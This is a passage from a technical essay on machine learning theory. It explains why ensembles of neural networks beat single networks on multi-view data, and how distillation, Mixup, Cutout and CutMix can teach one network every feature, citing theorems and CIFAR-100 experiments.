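Early in training, a network learns one feature for each class. Suppose it learns $v_1$ and $v_3$. All the multi-view examples contain one of these at full strength, and so do half of the single-view examples. Together these make up 90% of the training set. The network soon classifies them with large margins, so they hardly contribute to the gradient. It has too few examples that show $v_2$ or $v_4$ alone to learn a new feature from them, so it fits them through their noise, and training accuracy reaches 100%.

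On new examples of class 1, the same network gives roughly the following scores.

| Features of class 1 in the example | Share of the class | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 80% | 1 | 0 or 0.1 | correct |
| only $v_1$ | 10% | 1 | 0 or 0.1 | correct |
| only $v_2$ | 10% | 0 | 0 or 0.1 | wrong, or a guess |

The test accuracy is about 90%, perhaps slightly higher because of lucky guesses. Microsoft explains that the network has room for $v_2$ but misses it because almost all the examples that could have taught it this feature already have large margins.

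### Why one feature gets ahead

A multi-view example contains both features at the same strength, but the network doesn't learn both at once, because small differences at the start of training grow.

The network has several filters for class 1. Let $u_1$ be the largest overlap (inner product) of any of these filters with $v_1$, and let $u_2$ be the largest overlap with $v_2$. These will usually belong to two different filters. The activation behaves like $z^4$ for small inputs, so each overlap roughly follows the growth law from the previous section with $q=4$:

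$$\frac{du}{dt} = C u^3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t) = \frac{u(0)}{\sqrt{1 - 2C\,u(0)^2\, t}}.$$

The factor $C$, which is the same for both features, contains the learning rate, the share of the data in class 1 and the weight of that class's examples in the gradient. The formula diverges at time $1/(2Cu(0)^2)$, which is earlier for a larger starting value $u(0)$. Suppose the overlaps start at 0.10 and 0.11.

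| Time, in units of $1/C$ | Overlap that starts at 0.10 | Overlap that starts at 0.11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.129 | 0.153 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 0.183 | 0.281 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 | 2.8 |
| 41 | 0.236 | 1.245 | 5.3 |
| 41.3 | 0.240 | diverges | |

A lead of 10% is not unusual, because the largest of 100 standard Gaussian numbers is about 2.5 on average, and two such maxima typically differ by about 15%. If the lead had been only 1%, the trailing overlap would have grown to about seven times its starting value, instead of 2.4 times, by the time the leading one diverged.

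The exponent is essential here. With a squared ReLU, growth would be exponential and the ratio would stay at 1.1. With an ordinary ReLU, growth would be constant and the ratio would shrink towards 1. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore require an exponent of at least 3 in their proofs. They expect other smoothed versions of the ReLU to work too, provided the activation is quite flat near zero. Their theory is therefore open to the objection from the previous section that conclusions about patch data can reverse when the activation changes.

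The differential equation is a simplified version of the proof. Real overlaps don't diverge, because the activation becomes linear for larger inputs. Gradient descent also moves in finite steps, and $C$ changes over time. The proof therefore uses a lemma about two sequences with a common, varying growth factor. If one starts larger by a factor slightly above 1, then by the time it reaches constant size, the other has grown by at most a power of $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. Overlaps start at about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so with many classes the smaller overlap is still tiny at that point. The lemma resembles the classical analysis of the tensor power method, which finds the components of a tensor (an array of numbers with three or more indices) by repeatedly amplifying the component nearest to its current guess.

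### Why the other feature never catches up

A head start determines which feature the network learns first, but it doesn't explain why the other stays unlearned however long training lasts. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) separates these two questions for a related problem. The model fits a tensor by a sum of simple terms, and the target is itself a sum of mutually perpendicular terms. Each pair of a model term and a target term has an "activation clock", the time at which their overlap would diverge if the pair evolved alone. The paper proves that, in the limit of very small starting weights, the pairs with the earliest clocks form first, and later pairs form only from terms that are still free.

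Even when all the target terms are equally strong, the model of Yarotsky and colleagues learns them in an order determined by its random starting weights. This requires tensors with at least three indices, just as the patch theory requires an exponent of at least 3. For matrices, which have two indices, the strengths of the terms often determine the order. But a model with enough terms eventually learns every target term, because its loss measures the distance to the whole target, and a missing term keeps producing gradient until the model learns it.

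Classification is different, because one feature is enough to label a multi-view example. Once $u_1$ is large, the factor $C$ becomes small for both features. Allen-Zhu and Li bound the average weight of the multi-view examples in the gradient, summed over all training steps after every class has one well-learned feature. This sum is at most of order $k/\eta$ up to logarithms, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, for any polynomial training time. Growing a feature from its starting size to constant size takes a sum of order $k^2/\eta$. With many classes, the multi-view examples therefore supply only a small fraction of the gradient needed to learn the second feature.

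Other work has found the same dependence on small initial advantages. *Feature Purification* (2020) describes a first phase of training in which filters that start out slightly more correlated than usual with a feature go on to learn it, and calls this "lottery ticket winning". *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves a similar result for networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and if these all have the same initial magnitude, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate.

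The starting point does not affect the solution when the loss has a single minimum, as it does for a fixed kernel method with a standard penalty on large weights. Averaging several runs with different random seeds therefore changes nothing.

### The formal model

The theorems concern $k$ classes. Class $i$ has two features, the unit vectors $v_{i,1}$ and $v_{i,2}$, and all $2k$ features are perpendicular to each other. An input consists of $P = k^2$ patches, each of dimension $d$, where $d$ is a large power of $k$. From here on, $\mu$ denotes the share of single-view examples, not the signal vector of the previous section.

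To generate an input, choose its label $y$ at random and make it single-view with probability $\mu$. Include both features of class $y$, and include each feature of every other class with probability $s/k$, where $s$ is at most $k^{0.2}$. An input thus contains about $2s$ stray features. Each included feature $v$ occupies a constant number of patches, of the form

$$x_p = z_p v + \sum_{v'} \alpha_{p,v'}\, v' + \xi_p .$$

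Here $z_p$ is the strength of the feature in the patch and $\xi_p$ is Gaussian noise. The coefficients $\alpha_{p,v'}$ lie between 0 and $\gamma = k^{-1.5}$ and add a faint trace of any other feature. All the remaining patches contain only these faint traces and noise. The total strength of a feature, summed over its patches, depends on the kind of example:

| Feature | Multi-view example | Single-view example |
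|---|---|---|
| One feature of the true class, chosen at random | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Other feature of the true class | at least 1 | about $\delta = k^{-0.01}$ |
| Each stray feature of another class | at most 0.4 | at most $\Gamma$, which shrinks like a power of $1/\log k$ |

A single-view example still contains its class's second feature, but only weakly. The features may differ in strength, and the theorems allow almost any arrangement of them among the patches. All labels are correct, so label noise can't explain any improvement from using an ensemble on this data.

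The network has $R$ filters for each class and gives class $i$ the score

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sigma(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle), \qquad
\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{z^4}{4\beta^3} & 0\le z\le \beta,\\[6pt] z - \tfrac34\beta & z\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

This activation is the smoothed ReLU. The threshold $\beta$ shrinks slowly with $k$, and the two upper pieces join with equal values and slopes. The flat part suppresses the faint traces. With $k=100$, they could otherwise add up to 10, compared with about 1 from a real feature. Above $\beta$ the activation is linear, so strong features contribute in proportion to their strength. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that polynomials of constant degree also fail on this data, because they can't be both flat near zero and approximately linear further out. They conjecture that kernel methods can't learn the data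 efficiently either.

Two filters per class suffice for this data, one equal to each of the class's two features. With these filters, a multi-view input scores about 2 or more for its true class and at most about 0.8 for any other class. A single-view input scores about 1 for its true class and at most about $2\Gamma$ for any other. The theorems assume a network with many more filters, between a power of $\log k$ and $k$ per class, trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

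The four-feature example has only two classes, so it illustrates this model but isn't covered by the theorems, which hold for sufficiently large $k$. Allen-Zhu and Li say that for a small, fixed number of classes, one would give each class more features, and every network would then learn some subset of them.

### What a single network misses

By Theorem 1, if $k$ is sufficiently large and the learning rate is sufficiently small, gradient descent reaches a network with two properties after polynomially many steps, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(\log^2 k)}$.

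- It labels every training example correctly.
- Its test error lies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$.

For each class, the proof compares the two features' largest initial overlaps with the filters, adjusted for feature strength, and shows that one feature is almost always clearly ahead. A lead counts as clear if it exceeds a fraction $1/\log^2 R$, and typical leads are of order $1/\log R$, so near-ties become rare as the number of filters $R$ grows. The network learns the leading feature and not the other, so it misclassifies about half of the single-view inputs and almost nothing else.

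The network classifies a multi-view input correctly because the winning feature has strength at least 1, while any stray feature has strength at most 0.4. When a new single-view input mainly shows the losing feature, the filters hardly respond to that feature, so the true class gets a score only from the winning feature, which is present weakly, with strength $\delta$. The input also contains stray features of strength up to $\Gamma$, many of which the network has learned. For large enough $k$, $\Gamma$ is larger than $\delta$ and the network predicts a wrong class.

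"Large enough" is a strong condition here. With $\delta = k^{-0.01}$, the weak feature's strength falls to 0.1 only at $10^{100}$ classes. The appendix's detailed version of the theorem also allows $\delta = k^{-0.2}$, which reaches 0.1 at 100,000 classes. The mechanism looks plausible for far fewer classes, but the theorem isn't a quantitative result about datasets such as CIFAR-100.

The proof also shows how the network fits the single-view training examples in which its learned feature appears only at strength $\delta$. It memorises the noise in the patches that contain this feature, rather than in patches of pure noise. The filters already respond to those patches, so the slope of the activation there is of order $\delta^3$, compared with only $k^{-1.5}$ in the patches with the losing feature. With 100 classes and $\delta = k^{-0.2} \approx 0.4$, these values are about 0.06 and 0.001.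 The filters therefore pick up the noise in the patches with the learned feature much faster, until their response to it is large enough to classify the example.

This is another race between a signal shared by several examples and noise unique to one, like the one that Cao and colleagues analysed. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $N_s$ the number of single-view ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

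$$T_{\text{memorise}} \approx \frac{N}{\eta\,\delta^3}, \qquad T_{\text{learn missing feature}} \approx \frac{k^2 N}{\eta\,N_s}, \qquad \frac{T_{\text{learn missing feature}}}{T_{\text{memorise}}} \approx \frac{k^2\delta^3}{N_s}.$$

The first estimate is a bound from the proof, and the second comes from applying the cubic growth law to the single-view examples alone. A typical choice in the theory is $N_s = k^{1.2}$, which for 100 classes gives about 250 single-view examples in the training set, or two or three per class. The ratio is then about 2.5, so memorisation is faster. With more than about 630 single-view examples, or about six per class, the ratio falls below 1 and the network would probably learn the missing feature from them.

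The theory therefore requires single-view examples to be scarce in training, and its conditions limit their number. They make up 20% of the data in the four-feature example, which would be 100 of the 500 training images per class in CIFAR-100. The missing constants could make this limit much higher or lower, but the claim that too few examples remain to teach a new feature depends on how many remain as well as on their share of the data. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), which summarises the theory as a hypothesis about natural datasets, also attributes the memorisation to a shortage of remaining data.

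### What an ensemble finds

Theorem 2 concerns the average of $L$ networks, each trained as in Theorem 1 from its own random starting weights, where $L$ is of the order of some power of $\log k$. With the same high probability, the ensemble

- labels every training example correctly;
- has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$.

The ensemble's error is at least 490 times lower than that of any one member. For a given class, some members have learned the first feature and others the second, so with enough members the ensemble has both.

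The ensemble can classify an image correctly even if only a minority of its members have learned the feature it shows. Suppose ten networks are given an image of a car that shows only wheels, $v_2$, and a trace of $v_3$ at strength 0.1. Each member that has learned $v_2$ gives class 1 a score of 1. The others give class 1 a score near zero and class 2 at most 0.1. If three members have learned $v_2$, the average score is about 0.3 for class 1 and at most 0.1 for class 2. The ensemble is therefore right even though the other seven members classify the image wrongly or at random. A majority vote among a few members would be less reliable because it ignores how weak the evidence from those seven is.

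Suppose each network learns a given feature of a class with probability one half, independently of the other networks. All $L$ members of an ensemble then miss that feature with probability $2^{-L}$. If one member with the feature is enough for the ensemble to classify correctly, the expected test error is $\mu\, 2^{-L}$.

| Members $L$ | Chance that all miss a given feature | Expected test error in the four-feature example ($\mu = 20\%$) |
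|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

With ten members the expected error is $0.00098\mu$, which happens to be just below the bound in the theorem. The chance that the ensemble lacks at least one of the $2k$ features is at most $2k\cdot 2^{-L}$, so $L$ has to grow only like $\log k$ to keep this chance small. With 100 classes and ten members the chance is still about 18%, but one missing feature out of 200 lowers accuracy by only about $\mu/200$.

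### When one feature is stronger

These calculations assume that both features have the same chance, and real features such as wheels and headlights are unlikely to be so well matched. In the theory, the growth of an overlap is proportional to the average fourth power of the feature's strength in the multi-view examples. Write $S_1$ and $S_2$ for these averages. Feature 2 wins if its largest starting overlap satisfies

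$$u_2 > u_1\left(\frac{S_1}{S_2}\right)^{1/2}$$

by a small margin. If each feature occupies one patch and wheels appear at strength 1.2 while headlights appear at strength 1, then $S_1/S_2 = 1.2^4 \approx 2.07$, and headlights win only if they start with a lead of 44%.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature still wins with probability at least $R^{-O(1)}$, an inverse power of the number of filters. If $R$ is a power of $\log k$, as in Theorem 2, this probability is at least an inverse power of $\log k$, so an ensemble whose size is a larger power of $\log k$ will contain some members that learn the weaker feature. This bound is presumably why Theorem 2 uses relatively narrow networks, while Theorem 1 allows up to $k$ filters per class.

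With ordinary numbers, though, such an ensemble can be large. If each class has 100 filters with Gaussian starting weights and the weaker feature needs a lead of 44%, the calculated chance that a single network learns that feature is about 6%. Ten networks would then all miss it with a probability of more than one half, and it would take almost 80 to find it with a probability of 99%. The chance is even lower in wider networks, because the largest of many Gaussian numbers varies relatively little between random draws, so the weaker feature is less likely to get the lead it needs.

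According to Microsoft, an ensemble of 100 networks typically does no better than one of ten. This fits the case of evenly matched features, where ten networks already find almost all of them. It also suggests that features each network has only a few per cent chance of learning don't matter much on real images, since larger ensembles would otherwise keep improving. Features so weak that none of the 100 networks learns them would not affect this comparison. The result is also consistent with explanations other than the multi-view theory, because averaging out independent random errors would bring most of its benefit with the first ten networks too.

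### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The theory explains why the members are almost equally accurate even though they learn different features. Each single-view input shows one of its class's two features, chosen at random with equal probability. A network that has learned only one of them fails on the half of the class's single-view inputs that show the other. If one random seed leads a network to learn wheels and another leads it to learn headlights, the two networks mislabel different cars but at about the same rate.

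In the four-feature example, each network is wrong on 10% of new inputs if we count guesses as mistakes. Two independently trained networks are both wrong on 5% of inputs on average, and exactly one is wrong on another 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%. The theory predicts that the members of an ensemble share many of their mistakes, because all the mistakes fall on single-view inputs. It also predicts that some members are likely to be right on each of these inputs.

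The share of single-view inputs, $\mu$, also limits what an ensemble can gain. A single network misclassifies about $\mu/2$ of the inputs, so an ensemble can't raise accuracy by more than that. If every input showed all the features of its class, averaging wouldn't improve accuracy on this data, even if the networks had learned different features. On CIFAR-100, averaging ten of the networks mentioned at the start raised accuracy by about three points. If missed features were the only reason, about 6% of the test images would have to be single-view. The ensemble still mislabelled about 15% of the images. The theorem's data model doesn't produce this remaining error, so it must have other causes.

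To match the ensemble, a single network would need training examples that keep producing gradient for the second feature after it has learned the first. Distillation provides this gradient by replacing the true labels with the ensemble's output scores.

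## Teaching one network every feature: distillation and data augmentation

A single network is large enough to learn both features of every class, but ordinary training teaches it only one. Distillation changes the training targets, so the network's scores for an image can still have errors even when it classifies the image correctly. Data augmentation changes the images, so that the feature the network has already learned is sometimes missing.

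### What an ensemble's scores contain

In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) scores every training image, and a new network (the student) trains to reproduce those scores. In the earlier four-feature example, with cats as class 2, a photograph of a car might show both headlights and wheels, and the headlights might look faintly like a cat's eyes, so that the cat-eye feature $v_3$ is present at strength 0.1.

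Every member of a large ensemble has learned either headlights or wheels, so each gives this image a car score of about 1. About half have learned $v_3$ and give it a cat score of 0.1, while the rest have learned $v_4$ and give it 0. The average is $(1, 0.05)$, which Allen-Zhu and Li write as $(2, 0.1)$ because only the proportions matter here. On the same scale, a single network that has learned $v_4$ but not $v_3$ gives $(2, 0)$.

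Both pairs of scores are correct if the only target is the label "car". But a student that gives $(2, 0)$ has the wrong cat score, however confident it is that the image shows a car. To correct this score on all such images, the student needs a filter that responds to $v_3$. That filter also lets it recognise a cat that shows only $v_3$, which it would otherwise miss.

Trained networks usually have much larger scores, which hides the difference. If the teacher's scores are $(20, 1)$ and the student's are $(20, 0)$, the cat probabilities are about 6 in a billion and 2 in a billion, and this difference produces a negligible gradient. Practitioners therefore divide all scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the two cat probabilities are 13.0% and 11.9%.

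### The two distillation theorems

The algorithm that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse uses a temperature of $\log^2 k$, about 21 for 100 classes, and caps very large scores. The student trains on the true labels and, with a larger learning rate, on the teacher's scores. When it trains on the teacher's scores, each image's weight in the update of class $i$'s filters is the teacher's probability for class $i$ minus the student's, or zero if that difference is negative. Matching the teacher can therefore raise a student's score but never directly lower it.

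Theorem 3 concerns a student of the same size as each ensemble member, trained from new random weights on the same data. For sufficiently large $k$, with high probability, the student labels every training example correctly and has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$, the same bound as for the ensemble, where $\mu$ is again the share of single-view examples. This holds for at least 90% of the training steps.

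Many images carry information about each feature, which helps. In the formal model, a feature appears as a stray in a fraction $s/k$ of the images from other classes. With $s=1$ and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, that would be about 500 images per feature, compared with the two or three single-view examples per class in the earlier calculation.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network of the same design as the student. It's more surprising that this helps, since the teacher is no more accurate than the student would be with ordinary training. In Theorem 4, two networks $F$ and $G$ are trained separately on the true labels, and then $F$ is trained further to match $G$. This brings $F$'s test error down to at most $0.26\mu$, whereas both networks had an error of at least $0.49\mu$ before.

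The quarter comes from counting features. $F$ and $G$ have each learned one feature per class, and for each class these differ with probability one half. Together they have learned an average of 1.5 features per class, or $3k/2$ of the $2k$ features, so a quarter are missing from both. $F$ keeps its own features and acquires those of $G$ through the scores. It then fails on the single-view inputs that show a feature missing from both, which make up about $\mu/4$ of all inputs. This is also the expected error of an ensemble of two, so Allen-Zhu and Li describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble followed by distillation.

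This count requires a network to be almost equally likely to learn either feature of a class. Theorem 4 therefore assumes that the two features have nearly the same strength in multi-view examples. For each feature, the sum of the fourth powers of its strengths over its patches must lie between 1 and $1+o(1)$. If a network learns the stronger feature with probability $p$, the same reasoning gives an error of $\mu/2 - p(1-p)\mu$ after self-distillation. In the earlier example with wheels 1.2 times as strong as headlights, $p$ was about 94%, so self-distillation would lower the error only from $0.50\mu$ to $0.44\mu$.

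### Distilled networks on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li measured these effects with a ResNet-28-2, a 28-layer network of twice the standard width.

| Model | Test accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training (mean of ten) | 76.38% | |
| One network, self-distilled | 78.12% | 1.74 |
| One network, distilled from the ensemble | 79.03% | 2.65 |
| Ensemble of ten distilled networks | 80.35% | 3.97 |
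| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 81.13% | 4.75 |

Students distilled from an ensemble gained more than self-distilled ones, as the theory predicts, but the sizes of the gains don't match. In the theory, a distilled student gets almost all of the ensemble's gain and a self-distilled one gets about half. In these experiments, they got 56% and 37%. For the widest network tested, a ResNet-28-10, the figures were 72% and 64%, so a single teacher was nearly as useful as an ensemble of ten. This is hard to explain if the teacher contributes only its features.

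Ten distilled students had a mean accuracy of 78.94%, and averaging them added only 1.4 points, compared with 4.75 for ordinary networks. Allen-Zhu and Li take this to show that the students have already learned most of the ensemble's features and so differ less from each other. They add that random seeds and a non-convex loss can't be enough for a large ensemble gain, because the students had both. But I'd expect networks trained to copy the same scores to resemble each other under almost any theory of distillation, so the result is only weak evidence for the multi-view explanation.

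### Rival explanations

Self-distillation may instead work as extra regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler functions. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) proves a version of this for a classical regression problem with no feature learning and no random starting weights. Each round picks the function with the smallest penalty, for example on roughness, among those whose mean squared error on the training data is at most $\epsilon$. That function's predictions then replace the labels for the next round.

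The fit splits the labels into components and multiplies each by $d_j/(c+d_j)$, where $d_j$ is large for components that the penalty favours and $c$ depends on $\epsilon$ and the current labels. Each round of self-distillation multiplies the components by a similar factor again. If we hold $c$ at 0.1, a component with $d=1$ keeps 91% of its size after the first fit and 75% after two rounds of self-distillation, while one with $d=0.1$ keeps 50% and then 12.5%. The components that the penalty disfavours shrink faster, which limits the functions available to the solution. A few rounds may therefore reduce overfitting, but more rounds cause underfitting, and eventually the solution collapses to zero.

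This explanation doesn't need hidden features, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Allen-Zhu and Li found that self-distillation generally didn't help kernel models, which are close to the setting of Mobahi and colleagues. Repeated rounds of self-distillation might distinguish the two explanations. If each new student added a fresh random set of features, later rounds would help less and less but wouldn't hurt, whereas too much regularisation eventually would. Allen-Zhu and Li report that further rounds gave only very small gains, which fits both explanations if the regularisation hadn't yet become too strong.

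Another proposal is that a teacher's scores help only because they are less extreme than labels. Label smoothing also makes the targets less extreme, but without a teacher, by moving a little probability from the true class equally to all the others. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods when students had all or part of the teacher's training data. With all of CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 74.42% accuracy, label smoothing added 0.47 points and distillation added 2.12. With a tenth of the data, ordinary training reached 35.36%, label smoothing added 0.38 points and distillation added 25.46. Training students on only the teacher's top choice, instead of its scores, consistently reduced the gains.

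So the small probabilities on wrong classes contain useful information, as the multi-view theory requires. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that distilled image classifiers developed internal features more like the teacher's, and more like each other's, than ordinary students did. In distilled language models, the features were often less like the teacher's than those of ordinary students. The low-data results are less specific evidence for the theory than they look, because the teacher in those experiments had seen ten times as many images as its student, whereas the theorems concern a student with exactly the same data as its teacher.

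### Students that don't match their teachers

Students often fail to reproduce their teachers' predictions, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student and teacher predict the same class on test images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, the best of many training recipes reached about 86% agreement. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with this ensemble nearly as much.

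The main cause was optimisation. After 300 passes through the data, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its single ResNet-20 teacher on only 79% of the student's training images, and after 5,000 passes it agreed on 83%. The teacher's weights would have been a perfect solution. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement, but with 25% or less teacher weights it settled on a worse solution. Theorem 3 relies on gradient descent finding what the student can represent, which it failed to do in these networks.

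Closer agreement with the teacher can raise or lower a student's accuracy, depending on the teacher. Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the distillation data, which increased agreement in every case. The student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's when the teacher was a single network, but rose slightly when it was an ensemble of three. A student that is more accurate than its teacher must lose that advantage if it learns to copy the teacher perfectly. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) likewise argues that certain systematic deviations from the teacher are desirable.

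Theorem 4 is compatible with this, because its student keeps its own features and so differs from its teacher. The theory can also accommodate the high agreement with unrelated ensembles, since any two large ensembles should have nearly all the same features. The low agreement overall is harder to explain, because if teacher and student both had errors near zero, as in Theorem 3, they would have to agree on almost every image.

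Later evidence is mixed on whether matching the teacher more closely helps. In self-distillation with varying amounts of data, Lanzillotta and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between gains in agreement and gains in accuracy, although agreement never became perfect. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance.

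### Removing features from the training images

Data augmentation doesn't require a teacher network. If a network relies on headlights to identify cars, cropping them out of some training photographs gives those images small margins until the network learns to recognise wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that random cropping might work this way.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, proved that data augmentation can teach a single network every feature, for essentially the same multi-view data and network. They assume that, with some fixed probability, augmentation weakens one randomly chosen feature of a multi-view image and leaves the other at full strength. The weakened feature's strength can be below 0.4, the maximum for a stray feature. With high probability, the network then learns both features of every class and correctly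 classifies both single-view and multi-view test inputs.

If augmentation removed one feature from a tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, it would create about 5,000 single-view examples, far more than the 630 or so that the earlier estimate required. But the theorem assumes that augmentation removes one feature and leaves the other, instead of deriving this from an actual crop, which may remove both or neither.

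Li and colleagues also trained two standard networks on CIFAR-100 with different augmentations. Cutout blanks out a random region, Mixup blends two whole images, and CutMix pastes a region of one image into another.

| Augmentation | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.69% | 73.75% |
| Colour changes | 64.20% | 74.34% |
| Cutout | 66.86% | 77.60% |
| Random cropping | 69.27% | 77.83% |
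| Mixup | 67.41% | 75.55% |
| CutMix | 71.53% | 79.24% |
| Random cropping and Mixup | 71.39% | 79.59% |

These gains are as large as those from distillation, but they don't show which features the networks learned. Ensembles also still help after ordinary augmentation. The ResNets in the distillation experiments all trained with random crops, flips and Cutout, yet averaging the outputs of ten of them raised accuracy by several points. If missed features explain that gain, the individual networks failed to learn many features despite cropping and Cutout.

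### Blending two images

Mixup also blends the labels, so an image that is 70% car and 30% cat has target probabilities of 70% for car and 30% for cat. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where both shares are always one half.

In the data model used to analyse midpoint mixup, each class has two features. Every image contains both, in pairs of patches with strengths $\beta$ and $\delta - \beta$, so when one feature is strong, the other is weak. The remaining patches contain faint features of other classes, and there is no Gaussian noise. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies an image correctly after the other feature is set to zero. With high probability, ordinary training learns exactly one feature for almost all classes, while midpoint mixup learns both for every class.

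A simplified linear version shows why. Let an image be $x = \beta v_1 + (1-\beta)v_2$, with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and let the class score be $a_1\beta + a_2(1-\beta)$. If each class relies only on its first feature, with $a_1 = 10$ and $a_2 = 0$, the midpoint of a car with $\beta=0.9$ and a cat with $\beta=0.1$ has scores of 4.5 and 0.5. These give probabilities of 98% and 2% instead of the required 50% each. If $a_1 = a_2 = 10$ for both classes, both scores are 5 for any values of $\beta$, and the probabilities are right. Large margins on the original images don't remove the error, so the lagging feature continues to receive gradient.

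The theorems don't show an improvement in test accuracy, because every input in this model contains both features and learning one per class is enough. Learning both matters when a feature from the training data is absent later. To test this, Chidambaram and colleagues attached to each training image a second image from another class, fixed for each class, and replaced the second image with zeros at test time. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had a test error of 69.3% with ordinary training, 53.6% with midpoint mixup and 53.4% with standard Mixup, which draws the mixing shares at random.

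In Li and colleagues' theorem on mixing, the network responds more strongly to its features and copes better with noise, but it is no more accurate on clean data than without augmentation, so it still misses half of the single-view inputs. This is compatible with the previous result because Li and colleagues assume that an image's own features remain stronger than those blended into it, whereas at the midpoint both are equally strong. Standard Mixup also often violates this assumption. If the shares are uniformly random and we give each blend the label of one of its two images, with probability equal to that image's share, the label belongs to the weaker image a quarter of the time. The 3.7 points that Mixup added for VGG-16 also suggest that the theorem leaves out part of Mixup's effect.

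### Rare features and CutMix

A network can also miss a feature because few images contain it. In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) studied a two-class problem in which each input has one signal patch, whose feature is common, rare or extremely rare. One other patch contains strong noise and a weak common feature from a random class, and the rest contain weaker background noise. The network has one filter per class and an activation function with a positive slope everywhere.

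As in the model with one signal patch and one noise patch, features and noise compete early in training, and here a feature grows more slowly if fewer images contain it. The assumptions put the speeds in the following order, from fastest to slowest: common features, strong noise, rare features, background noise, extremely rare features. All three training methods fit the original training data perfectly, but with high probability they differ on new inputs:

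- Ordinary training learns only the common features and does no better than chance on the others, because it memorises the strong noise first.
- Cutout also learns the rare features, because it sometimes removes the strong noise patch. It can't remove all the background patches, so it still guesses on extremely rare features.
- CutMix learns all the features and has almost no test error.

If 80% of inputs have common features, 15% have rare ones and 5% have extremely rare ones, the theorems give test errors of about 10%, 2.5% and 0%. In Oh and Yun's simulations with these proportions, each method learned the predicted features, even though the other settings didn't meet all the technical assumptions.

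CutMix works for a similar reason to midpoint mixup's. If three of an image's eight patches come from a cat and five from a car, the target is 3/8 cat and 5/8 car, whichever three cat patches are used. A network that relied on one cat patch would give very different scores depending on whether that patch was among the three. Oh and Yun prove that at the minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch of every training image in a class contributes the same amount to the output. This includes the noise patches, so the network learns every feature but also memorises noise. They warn that this memorisation could hurt performance on real images.

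An ensemble probably wouldn't help with this data. Ordinary training misses some features because they are rare, so every member misses the same ones regardless of its random starting weights. A student distilled from the ensemble's scores couldn't learn those features either.

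## Tests of the ensemble theory on images and synthetic data

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ensembles help on data they designed to have several features per class. Experiments are needed to show whether ensembles of real image classifiers gain accuracy for the same reason. The main rival explanation is that averaging reduces random variation in the networks' predictions. In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li ran four experiments that they took as evidence against this explanation and for their own, in which single networks miss some features. Later work explains some of their results differently. Some of this work measures more directly whether networks with different random seeds learn different features.

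### Averaging as variance reduction

The Brier score of a prediction is the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the fact that for any $L$ networks with average prediction $\bar f$,

$$B(\bar f) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} B(f_\ell) \;-\; \mathrm{Var}(f_1,\dots,f_L).$$

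Suppose that two networks give the true class of a two-class image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.50. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.6, which has a Brier score of 0.32. The difference of 0.18 is the variance of the networks' predictions, summed over both classes. Averaging never gives a worse Brier score than the members' mean, but it can lower accuracy. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, their average of 0.4 still has a better Brier score than the members' mean, but the ensemble misclassifies an image that one member classified correctly.

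The identity holds whatever the members have learned, so it also holds in the multi-view theory, where members disagree about a car with only its wheels visible because only some of them have learned to recognise wheels. Averaging therefore removes variance in both explanations, but they differ on where the variance comes from and what else could remove it.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a precise version of the rival account for random-feature models,

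$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x).$$

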